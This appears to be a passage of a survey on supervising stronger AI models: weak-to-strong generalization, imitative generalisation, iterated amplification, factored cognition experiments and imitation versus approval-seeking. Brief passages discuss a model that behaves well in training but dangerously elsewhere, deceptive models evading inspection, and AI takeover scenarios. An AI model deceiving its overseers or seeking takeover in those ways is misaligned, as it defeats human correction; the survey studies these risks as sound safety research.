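In the easy-to-hard experiments, the training labels were right. A developer may also have to train on labels for hard questions that are often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, imitated this by putting a small language model in the place of the human judge. Their procedure has three steps:

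1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which builds on the same procedure, writes it as

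PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

Suppose these accuracies come from 100 yes-or-no questions. The supervisor gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The student might agree with it on 56 of the 60 and on 24 of the 40. The student is then also right on the other 16 of the 40, where it disagrees with a wrong answer, so it gets 56 + 16 = 72 right. The two models agree on 80 questions. A perfect copy of the supervisor would agree on all 100 but get only 60 right. A test of agreement with the supervisor would therefore favour the copy, and recognising the better student requires labels from another source.

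Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful change to the training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | About 50% when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | A term in the loss that rewards confidence, nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the last one's labels |
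| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, a gain of about 10 to 20 points |

The poorest result comes from reward modelling, the task most like training a learned judge. Burns and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Pretraining may teach a model more about facts than about what a particular group of raters likes, as Wang and colleagues' results with forum votes also suggest. If so, the student would have little besides bad labels from which to learn the raters' standards.

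### When the student copies the mistakes

The student is trained to match the supervisor's labels, so it is surprising that it does better than the supervisor. Part of the improvement may come from removing noise, as with Goldberg's clinicians, but Burns and colleagues mainly credit pretraining. They think the large model already represents the task well internally, and the labels only need to get it to draw on that representation. With unlimited labels and training, however, they expect the student to copy its supervisor perfectly and the PGR to fall to zero.

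They saw signs of this copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the reward modelling task, stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. On the language datasets, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones.

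The extra loss term is meant to limit copying. It rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. This works if the student's first guess is usually better than the label. When the student was not much stronger than its supervisor, the term helped little or made the results worse. It would presumably also strengthen a confident misconception from pretraining.

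*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives some theoretical support for these findings. It derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on the supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is .20 and the disagreement is .05, on the same measure, the student's error is at most .15. This result depends on the assumptions, since a student that answered at random would also disagree with its supervisor.

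### Small models and people make different mistakes

The main objection to these experiments, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a small model is a poor substitute for a person. Large language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they are likely to be very good at predicting what people will say, including when people are wrong. The students in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting the errors of small models. A human simulator may therefore be much easier to learn than a simulator of a small model, and the measured PGR may be higher than human supervision would achieve.

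The kind of mistake also matters. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. People's shared misconceptions are often easy to imitate because they are simple rules, such as the assumption that each case in a table of hospital cases is a different patient.

Their second concern is that the large models had probably seen people do these tasks well. Pretraining text almost certainly includes science questions like those in one dataset, along with the answers. If a future model's knowledge goes beyond anything people have written down, it may be harder to draw out. To test this, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. Those models still did much better than AlexNet. This is useful evidence against the second concern,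 but it doesn't address the first.

An experiment with human supervisors would be more convincing. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds label questions for a strong model. A similar test could have adults label questions that have known answers but that adults often get wrong. The strong model's predictions on those questions would show whether it had learned the truth or the popular mistake.

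The effect of a very wide gap between supervisor and student is also unclear. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used image models and varied how long the supervisor had trained. The PGR was high when the supervisor was close to the student's ceiling accuracy of 74%, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. The pattern was similar for chess puzzles, but on the language datasets the PGR rose with the size of the student. Results from one kind of task are therefore a poor guide to another, and none of the gaps studied so far shows what would happen with a model far beyond human ability.

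### Combining both problems, and tasks with no answer key

Judges may be reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, simulated this by training small models on easy questions with correct answers and having them label hard ones for a larger student model. They trained the small models one after another, with each concentrating on the parts of answers that earlier ones had got wrong, and then combined their predictions in a weighted vote. On hard questions, this improved the small models by up to 6% and the student by a little over 2%, so better supervisors produced a better student, but most of their improvement did not carry over.

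All of these experiments used questions whose answers researchers could check. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied two tasks that have no answer key. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model played the human expert and scored the work out of 100. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, and Ye and Benton treated these gains as the full performance gap.

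They then replaced the expert with a weak grader built on the same model they were training. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans, or about 3 and 7 points. Further training against the weak grader lowered the expert's scores. Even these modest results depended on the expert, whose scores they used to decide when to stop training.

The results were much better when Ye and Benton repeatedly fine-tuned the grader on new written assessments from the expert. The story writer recovered about 80% of the gap with as little as a twentieth of the expert assessments that direct training used, and Haiku recovered all of it with a tenth. Graders trained on the expert's scores without the written reasons were less reliable.

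This is good news for developers whose experts are competent but short of time. It is weaker evidence about questions too hard for the experts, because the expert in these experiments was stronger than the model it supervised. The expert's own scores also set the ceiling. The expert wouldn't deduct points for a flaw it couldn't see in a research plan, so a PGR of 100% means it rated the plans as highly as it would have after direct training, whether or not the plans would work.

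### Letting people choose the explanation

*Imitative generalisation* lets people decide how to generalise to harder cases, which weak-to-strong training leaves to the network. Paul Christiano proposed the idea as "learning the prior", and Barnes (2021) describes a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. It starts from a set of cases with known answers and aims to predict the answers to a different set.

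The method searches for a written explanation, z, that does two things. People must find it plausible, and it must help them predict the known answers. Each possible explanation gets a score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is the probability people assign to the explanation z before they see how well it fits the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would assign to the known answer y in case x if they accepted the explanation. The sum covers all the known cases, and the best explanation has the highest score.

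Barnes gives the example of recognising dog breeds from photos. The people involved don't know what a husky looks like, but they have some labelled photos, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. One explanation is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf. Another is that a photo shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white. Suppose that there are 20 photos, and that the second explanation fits them slightly better because the snow is easier to see than the shape of the dog. With natural logarithms, the scores might be:

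| | Wolf-like dog | White bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| P(z) | .01 | .00001 |
| Probability given to each correct label | .90 | .95 |
| log P(z) | −4.61 | −11.51 |
| Sum over 20 photos | −2.11 | −1.03 |
| Score | −6.71 | −12.54 |

The wolf-like dog explanation is chosen because people find it 1,000 times more plausible. A network trained directly on the photos doesn't use this plausibility judgment and could easily learn to detect snow instead. People given the chosen explanation can correctly label a husky on grass.

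However, an explanation's plausibility counts only once, while its fit to the labels counts for every photo. If the probabilities stayed the same, the white-pixel explanation would score higher with 128 or more photos. The search would then need to find a fuller description of the dog, perhaps including its ears and tail, that predicted the labels equally well.

People can't score millions of explanations against millions of cases, so models do most of the work:

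1. People rate the plausibility of some explanations, and of answers to some cases given an explanation. One model learns to predict each kind of rating.
2. A search uses these models to find the explanation with the highest score.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of explanation, people rate some of them and the models train again.
4. People use the winning explanation to answer a random sample of the new cases, and a final model learns to predict their answers to the rest.

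The final model trains on a sample of the cases it will have to answer, which avoids the distribution shift between the old and new cases. Like a human simulator, it predicts what people would say, but these people have an explanation drawn from far more data than they could study themselves, so their answers can be better than any they would have given without it.

Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and most of the difficulties concern z, the written explanation. An explanation of everything a large network had learned would be too long for people to read in full, so they would need AI systems to help them find and use the relevant parts. Searching through long texts is also hard, because text has no gradient to show which change would improve the score. Barnes suggests having people propose explanations and training a model to make similar proposals.

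Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People recognise dogs easily but would struggle to describe every visual cue they use, and Barnes doubts that written instructions could teach someone how proteins fold. Instead, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that one unit detects dogs' ears. People could then use the network without following every calculation. But a note might label a snow detector as a husky detector, and the labelled photos would not expose the error. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector responded to white ground and not to ears or fur.

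People's sense of what is plausible may also fail on unfamiliar subjects. They know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the weather, but they may have no useful intuition about a new theory of proteins. A simple, well-written explanation could then beat a correct one that sounds strange, unless the known cases were enough to distinguish the two.

Christiano and colleagues use their vault example to raise a deeper objection. The explanation that best predicts the camera's picture might describe the room entirely in terms of particles, or of something people have no concept for, and may not mention diamonds or robbers. People could use it to predict the picture and still not know whether the diamond was there. They would first have to work out which parts of the explanation corresponded to a diamond, and a model trained to do this for them could be another human simulator.

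## Repeatedly distilling a person who is helped by the model

In imitative generalisation, people answer hard questions with the help of a written explanation. They could also get help from the model they are training, as they do in *iterated distillation and amplification*, which alternates between two steps. *Amplification* lets a person use copies of the current model, so that together they answer better than either could alone. Distillation then trains the model to give the combined answer directly.

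Suppose a fact-checker has half an hour for each claim:

1. At first the model is useless, so she does what she can alone. The model learns to predict her answers, including those to small questions such as what an official table counts.
2. She takes a harder claim, that more than seven million patients are on a waiting list. She asks copies of the model which table covers it, whether the table counts patients or cases, and how many patients have several cases. She then combines the replies into a verdict that would have taken her hours alone.
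3. The model trains on verdicts of this kind until it can give them without the smaller questions.
4. She uses the improved model on claims that are harder still, and the cycle repeats.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes that with unlimited data, training time and model size, this process would produce a model that answers as a huge tree of people would, each able to consult others.

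### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

The blog post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains how the method resembles AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned two functions of the board position: p, which predicts the move the program will eventually choose, and v, which predicts who will win. To choose a move, it ran 1,600 steps of a search guided by p and v. The search amplified p by finding better moves than p alone. The distillation step was training p to predict the result of the search. A better p made the search stronger, which gave p a better target.

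Iterated amplification has nothing equivalent to winning a game of Go. A Go game has a winner even if both sides play badly, and Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* notes that anyone can check the result by counting territory. When AlphaGo Zero overrated some kind of position, it lost games from there, and v was trained on those losses. In amplification, nothing in the training would expose a wrong idea about hospital tables that a fact-checker shares with her model, because the only standard for a good answer is how she chooses her questions and combines the replies. OpenAI similarly notes that the method behind AlphaGo Zero reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one up.

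### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the method on five computational puzzles. They call the model X and the person H. Since asking H for every training example would take too long, they also train a second model, H′, to imitate H's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and turning the replies into an answer. Four processes run in parallel:

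1. H answers sampled questions with X's help. H asks a fixed number of subquestions, X replies to each, and H gives a final answer. The software records every step.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains to give the answers from process 3 directly.

The researchers used a program written for each puzzle as H instead of a person, so the experiment tested the training loop but not whether people can divide up questions. The program could also look up basic facts about a puzzle and always got the right answer.

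| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Requests to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many repeats of the same shuffle? | Ask about half as many repeats, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
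| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries matching a pattern with blanks add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

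X began by answering at random, but it learned all five puzzles in only slightly more training steps than a network trained on correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X first had to produce the answers.

The network trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. Christiano and his co-authors report that with amplification, tens of thousands of examples from H were enough, though three of the five counts in the table are 10,000 or lower. X still trained on a huge number of answers, but H′ produced them. If a person took five minutes over each request, 24,000 requests would take 2,000 hours, or about one working year, and ten million would take over 400 working years.

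### One question through two rounds

Suppose a shuffle moves the item in position 1 to position 5, the item in 5 to 2, the item in 2 to 7, and the item in 7 to 3. Where does an item that starts in position 1 end up after four shuffles? The right answer is position 3.

In the first round, X can only guess. H splits the four shuffles into two and two, and asks where an item in position 1 will be after the first two. X guesses 6. H then asks where an item in position 6 will be after two more, X guesses 4, and H gives the wrong answer, 4. But H can answer two-shuffle questions without help. For an item in position 1, it looks up where position 1 leads (5) and where position 5 leads (2), and answers 2. Likewise, it finds that an item in position 2 will be in position 3 after two shuffles. X trains on many answers like these, for many different shuffles, and learns to answer any two-shuffle question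 itself.

In the second round, H gets the four-shuffle question again and asks the same first subquestion. This time X answers 2. H asks where an item in position 2 will be after two more shuffles, X answers 3, and H gives the right answer. X then trains on correct answers to four-shuffle questions until it can give them in one step. The wrong answers from the first round do little lasting harm, because the software uses each example about ten times and then discards it.

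Two questions about four shuffles are then enough to answer one about eight. If H split a 63-shuffle question all the way down, there would be 31 questions on five levels. With a trained X, H asks only two subquestions and looks up one more shuffle. (The real experiment had no separate rounds. X trained on easy and hard questions together and mastered the easy ones first.)

### Why copying the split may take less data

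In this puzzle, H asks about half the number of shuffles, asks again from the position the first answer gives, and looks up one more shuffle if the number is odd. This short rule is the same for every shuffle and starting position, so H′ can learn it from a few thousand examples. A network that imitates the whole answer has to learn to follow an item through as many as 63 moves. Christiano and colleagues expect H's part to be easier to learn than the whole answer on realistic tasks too, because splitting up a question with X's help is never harder than answering it without X.

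The saving depends on reusing the same kind of split for many claims. A fact-checker's questions about a hospital table may not help her check a claim about a senator's voting record. If every claim needs its own approach, H′ may have almost as much to learn as a model that predicts her verdicts directly. Christiano and colleagues accept that real tasks will need many more examples.

*What we do and why* (2019) describes Ought's attempt at this with GPT-2. Ought trained the model on examples of how people split up estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh. Even after Ought put the data into a rigid format, the model's steps matched people's only 15% of the time. On factual questions that required several searches, a GPT-2 system that split each question and searched for the parts got about 30% right. Current models are far more capable, so these figures mainly show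 that a rule for splitting questions is harder to learn when people use ordinary language.

The method also assumes that a person can split questions she can't answer into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks, and each of these questions could be split further. She would then decide how to weigh lower cost against reliability, and X would learn this value judgment along with the facts. The split can be inefficient, because the answer from ten copies of X working together is a useful training target even if it is only slightly better than the answer from one.

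### Can people divide up real problems?

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve complex problems by dividing them into parts that someone else can solve without knowing the whole. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an early test from 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on math problems in ten-minute turns, each passing notes and code to someone new. They worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started.

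One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each, but the time varied widely. After 41 players, the code for one problem still had a one-line bug, because ten minutes was too short to understand the code and find it. A participant later said that progress was best when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans warn that they did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work and that the players were inexperienced. A relay is also a chain in which each player has to understand the earlier work, rather than a tree of separate questions.

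Ought did try trees, but found that any interesting task needed an enormous one. In March 2019 it switched to dividing up the evaluation of answers, which is often easier than producing them. In one game, a judge decided which of two experts had honestly described a music review. The experts had read it, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a different judge chose between the experts' answers in the same way. These trees also grew too large. One took 195 assignments, shared among 22 people over more than two months, and still produced no verdict. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that the approach worked reliably.

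Ought (2020) then reported a simpler experiment on film reviews. Experts wrote claims about the reviews, about half of them false, and supported each with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations that counted against the claims. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full trees, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%). It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. The 69% is probably too favourable, because Ought chose the passing mark and the way of combining judges' estimates after seeing the data. Three other settings gave between 55% and 67%. Iterated amplification would also need larger trees to work better than smaller ones, and the results did not show whether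 they did.

The failures show why the division was difficult. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. They did not establish that the reviewer was glad because of the politics, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this gap, which could not be shown with a quotation.

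Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and moved on to forecasting software, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*. The results are discouraging for small trees and for people with little practice, but they don't rule out better strategies or larger trees. Some problems may be impossible to divide. Hubinger notes that the method would fall short if hard problems required flashes of insight that a tree of people could not reproduce.

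### How errors pass from round to round

Suppose that each question splits into two, and that the answer is right only if both replies are. Let aₙ be X's accuracy at level n, and let r be the share of correct answers that survive each distillation. If errors are independent and a wrong reply never leads to a right answer, then

aₙ₊₁ = r · aₙ²

With a₁ and r both at .99, accuracy falls to .97 at the second level, .93 at the third, .86 at the fourth and .73 at the fifth. The last figure is .99³¹, and the full tree for 63 shuffles has 31 questions. Distillation avoids asking all those questions, but unless something corrects the mistakes, they accumulate as if H had asked every one. If the error rates were 0.01% instead of 1%, accuracy at the fifth level would be .997.

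The 2018 experiment followed this pattern with much smaller losses. X was always less accurate than the combination of H′ and X that it imitated, and that combination was slightly less accurate than X was one level down. The losses stayed manageable because accuracy on the easiest questions soon approached 100%. AlphaGo Zero's network also lost some playing strength each time it imitated the search, but the search added more than the imitation lost. Iterated amplification likewise needs a person's help to add more than imitation loses.

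**Copied mistakes.** If the fact-checker never asks what a table counts, H′ won't ask either, and every later verdict that relies on such a table may contain the same error. More rounds won't help, because X answers only the questions it receives. Mistakes in X's replies are easier to catch, provided H checks the replies. In the shortest-path puzzle, for example, the program gets two suggestions for the first point on the route and rejects any that isn't next to the starting point. If both pass, it compares distances to choose between them. To guard against human mistakes, Ought gave the same task to several people and let them vote. Voting helps less with copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

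As X improves, H′ receives replies unlike those in its training records. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting new examples from H throughout training, much as DAgger does for a model that imitates a chain of steps. They also had H′ get its replies from an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one, which seemed to make training more stable. X also has to be trained on every kind of subquestion it will receive. For the puzzles, the researchers could choose a mix of questions that covered every kind. But nobody can list in advance every subquestion a fact-checker might ask, and the 2018 paper leaves this problem to the system's designer.

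Distillation can lose ability when a network can't learn to do in one step what the slow process does in many. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, give multiplication as an example. A model could learn to split 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, and later to split larger products into ones it already knew. But a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step even from correct answers, and training it on its own answers would generally make learning harder. They suggest using reinforcement learning for the distillation step, or keeping the slow process for questions where the fast model is unreliable. These remedies were only proposals, since the 2018 experiment was the only published implementation they knew of at the time.

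Hubinger worries that a model may imitate well in training but learn to behave dangerously elsewhere. One proposed remedy is for the person to inspect each new model with the previous model's help, using tools that reveal the new model's internal workings and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Another is to train the model directly to reduce the risk found by such an inspection. Both remedies need inspection tools that work even on a deceptive model, and Hubinger treats whether such tools are possible as an open question. *Learning from Evolving Errors* (2026), a more recent proposal, addresses the more ordinary problem of correcting a student's mistakes as they change during distillation.

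### When the slow process is a model's own reasoning

Many recent methods repeat this cycle without the person. A language model produces a better answer than usual by reasoning at length or using additional information, and training teaches it to do as well without that help. The training of RM-R1, the 2025 judge that learned to reason before giving its verdict, still used recorded preferences to decide which verdicts to reward. Other methods use human judgment less directly.

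In *self-distillation*, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives help that the student does not, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) gives this help in two ways on mathematics problems. One prompt gives the model a reference solution and tells it to reach the same final answer by its own reasoning. The other gives it a model-generated solution and asks only for the final answer, so the model can disagree with that solution. The first prompt can bring in a person's work through the reference solution. With the second, a convincing mistake could enter the training data unless the model or a separate check catches it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the model's reflections as the help, on tasks where the model seldom succeeds but gets detailed feedback.

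*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" process that relies on a stronger model. The teacher, a DeepSeek model, worked through tasks such as using websites, producing five million training examples for a smaller model. For each correct use of a tool, the developers added three wrong ones, such as booking a flight for a date in the past. In a later stage, the smaller model sees a failed attempt and the teacher's critique, and learns to produce the corrected version. This addresses copied mistakes by training the smaller model to recover from errors, but both the examples and the critiques come from another model. Any human standards enter through the choice of tasks and what the teacher had already learned.

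*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) points out that a stronger teacher also makes it hard to tell whether the cycle itself adds anything, and its experiment removed the teacher. A model wrote programs in a small language for transforming text, and software ran them to check exactly whether they worked. The model improved every round, but the gains did not accelerate. In every training run, the original model overtook the trained one when both had many attempts at each problem.

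Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving any problem in one attempt. With 100 independent attempts, it solves about 87% of problems. Training might produce a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model solves 30 times as many problems with one attempt but fewer with 100. Training has made rare successes common without adding new ones, which is how the experiment's results were interpreted. The result may not apply to iterated amplification with a person, because splitting a problem well can lead to an answer that the model would never reach by repeated guessing. But it shows that steady improvement from round to round is weak evidence that a model is gaining new abilities.

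A discussion among several models could also serve as the slow process. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. Each model gave its own answer, discussed the question with the others for up to ten rounds, and then answered again alone. One task was to estimate the number of disks in a jar from a photograph. The mean squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was .230 for the first individual answers and .195 for the average of each group's three answers. It fell to .164 for the answers the groups agreed on and .159 for the final individual answers. The typical individual estimate was off by a factor of about 3 before discussion and about 2.5 after.

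The groups' agreed answers also beat averages of separate answers when the models assessed research papers, looked for signs of sabotage by an AI agent, and forecast World Cup results. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. This suggests that asking several copies to discuss the same subquestion would be a poor way to catch mistakes in iterated amplification. The finding doesn't rule out iterated amplification itself, which usually relies on copies but gives them different subquestions.

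Barrera-Lemarchand and his co-authors did not train the models on the models' own conclusions. The next step would be to train each model to give its final answer without the discussion. Human judgment would still matter in the paper-reviewing task, because the models reached their marks without human help but the researchers measured accuracy against the verdicts of the conference's human reviewers. On 82 of the 100 papers, the models' final marks repeated what their group had agreed, so training on those marks would also copy the group's mistakes.

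## Copying the judge or seeking the judge's approval

In the 2018 experiment on iterated amplification, the model X learned to give the same answers as the slower process it imitated. Its developers could instead have rewarded X for answers that a judge scored highly. Human answers can be used for either kind of training. Suppose a fact-checking office has 1,000 finished articles and an editor's marks for several drafts of each. A model trained on the articles learns to write what the fact-checkers would write. A reward model trained on the marks can score new drafts, and a second model can learn to write whatever scores highest.

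If the fact-checkers open with an official figure in 70% of articles, a patient's story in 29% and a joke in 1%, a model trained to copy them does the same. A model trained for approval uses whichever opening scores highest, even one that no fact-checker has ever written. It can do better than the people it learned from, because they may recognise better work than they can produce. It can also write something bad that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

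### The case for copying

In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers the simplest version of copying, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main attraction is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would.

Christiano thinks some obvious objections to copying a person have answers. A person is never in a machine's position, but she could operate the machine by remote control while the model learned to predict her commands. She may also be bad at the task, but an earlier model could help her while the new model learned to copy what she does with that help, as in iterated amplification.

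He finds it harder to answer the objection that a machine may be unable to do what the person does. Suppose someone is teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the rest of the time the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over as she does. By many natural measures, the robot matches her best if it fails every time, because she sometimes fails but never succeeds slowly. Ordinary training on her demonstrations has the same flaw, because the robot can't make three-second successes more likely and so can reduce its cross-entropy only by making failures more likely.

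The problem is harder to see in written work. A fact-checker writes "the hospital confirmed the figure" after phoning the hospital, but a language model can learn to write the same sentence even if it can't phone anyone.

The teacher wants a slow success from the robot, which she would never produce herself. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that a machine will do only what its user would do, and that users wouldn't want such a guarantee anyway. He thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximising a score, but he also wanted to avoid some of the problems this brings.

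### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a middle course in which a person changes how they work so that the machine can copy them. He presents it as a game between Hugh, a person; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, another AI system that looks at their work and guesses who did which. Hugh must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh.

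In the block-stacking example, Eva can identify Arthur if his pile collapses, because Hugh always succeeds. If Arthur takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, Eva can still identify him by his speed until Hugh slows down too. Arthur has then learned to succeed slowly, which plain imitation discouraged. Nobody has to define success, but Eva must be able to learn to tell it from failure, and Hugh must understand what she is looking for.

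The training never rewards Arthur for results in the outside world, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But Arthur can learn only tasks that he and Hugh can both do in ways Eva can't tell apart. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to move at all.

The game also takes a lot of Hugh's time. Christiano suggests that once Arthur is in use, the system could consult Hugh on only a few decisions, chosen at random or because another system suspects a mistake. He notes in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that ordinary imitation learning probably already involves some meeting halfway, through the kinds of task researchers focus on.

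### "Just Imitate Humans?" and the replies

Michael Cohen's 2019 forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* asked whether plain copying was enough. He imagined a group of people in a house who respond to whatever appears on a computer, and a model that learns to predict what they type. Developers would stop training the model once it was accurate and run many fast copies. Cohen thought this seemed fairly safe, and asked whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

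Cohen was not persuaded by Christiano's blocks example. He wrote that a good enough predictor would learn everything people do that it can learn, and that wanting it to solve the task in its own way was just a wish for safe general AI. This is a reasonable answer when the work is all typing, since a model can produce any text a person can. It doesn't help when the person has information or physical abilities the model lacks. Cohen thought meeting halfway was no better than imitation and might combine the disadvantages of both approaches.

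A critic who had written an earlier post on the dangers of imitation raised a different worry. Human planning is full of shortcuts and restrictions, so perfect planning may be a simpler pattern. A network might therefore learn to plan in general before it learned to plan like a person, and be dangerous in the meantime. Cohen replied that the data would rule out a superhuman planner, because the people in the house never did anything such a planner would do. The critic called this a very good argument but doubted that neural networks discard hypotheses so neatly.

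Another critic argued that dangerous AI could arrive before accurate copies of people, because a copy has to reproduce people's quirks whether or not they matter, while a system trained to reach a goal can ignore them. Cohen answered that a system trying to take over the world would also need a detailed model of people. The same critic asked what would happen if the copies worked out that they were copies, a situation the original people never faced. Cohen suggested asking what those people would do if called in at that moment, and he didn't expect well-adjusted people to cause a catastrophe. The critic remained sceptical but thought the idea might belong in a mix of approaches.

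Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, respond to six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator could cause human extinction. Even if they are right about all six, a copy that poses no threat to humanity can still misread hospital tables exactly as the person it copies does. Their argument also covers only imitation. A frozen copy can't keep learning on the job as a person would, and developers who add another kind of training to fix this need a new safety argument.

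### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

In the same discussion, Cohen proposed that a copy should hand a decision back to people when it expected to learn a lot from their choice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed a related method and proved guarantees for it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Earlier guarantees, such as DAgger's, assume a task that can restart, such as a kart race. The new ones also cover tasks that never restart, such as a long email correspondence with a client.

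The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the person, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities whenever she makes a decision. It then chooses each action in three steps:

1. It ranks the models from most to least probable. It keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
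2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to decide.

Suppose it has kept three models of a fact-checker:

| | "True" | "False" | "Unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Model 3 | 55% | 25% | 20% |
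| Imitator's own answer | 55% | 20% | 5% |

The last row adds up to 80%, so the imitator asks her 20% of the time. If model 1 is correct, the total chance of a "false" verdict is 20% from the imitator plus 20% × 20% from her, or 24%. In general, if the imitator asks with probability q, no action becomes more than 1 + q times as likely as it would be if she made every decision, so an action she would never take still has zero probability.

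These factors multiply over many steps, so ten decisions like this one could make a bad sequence of actions about six times as likely (1.2¹⁰). Safety therefore depends on questions becoming rare, and Cohen and his co-authors prove that they do. They also prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, the correct model always stays among those kept, where w is its prior probability. They use these results to derive an upper limit on the probability of a bad event under the imitator, based on its probability with the person in charge.

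They tried the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. With 531,441 possible models of the agent, the imitator asked her an average of about 487 questions while making roughly 12,300 recommendations, a rate of 4%. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

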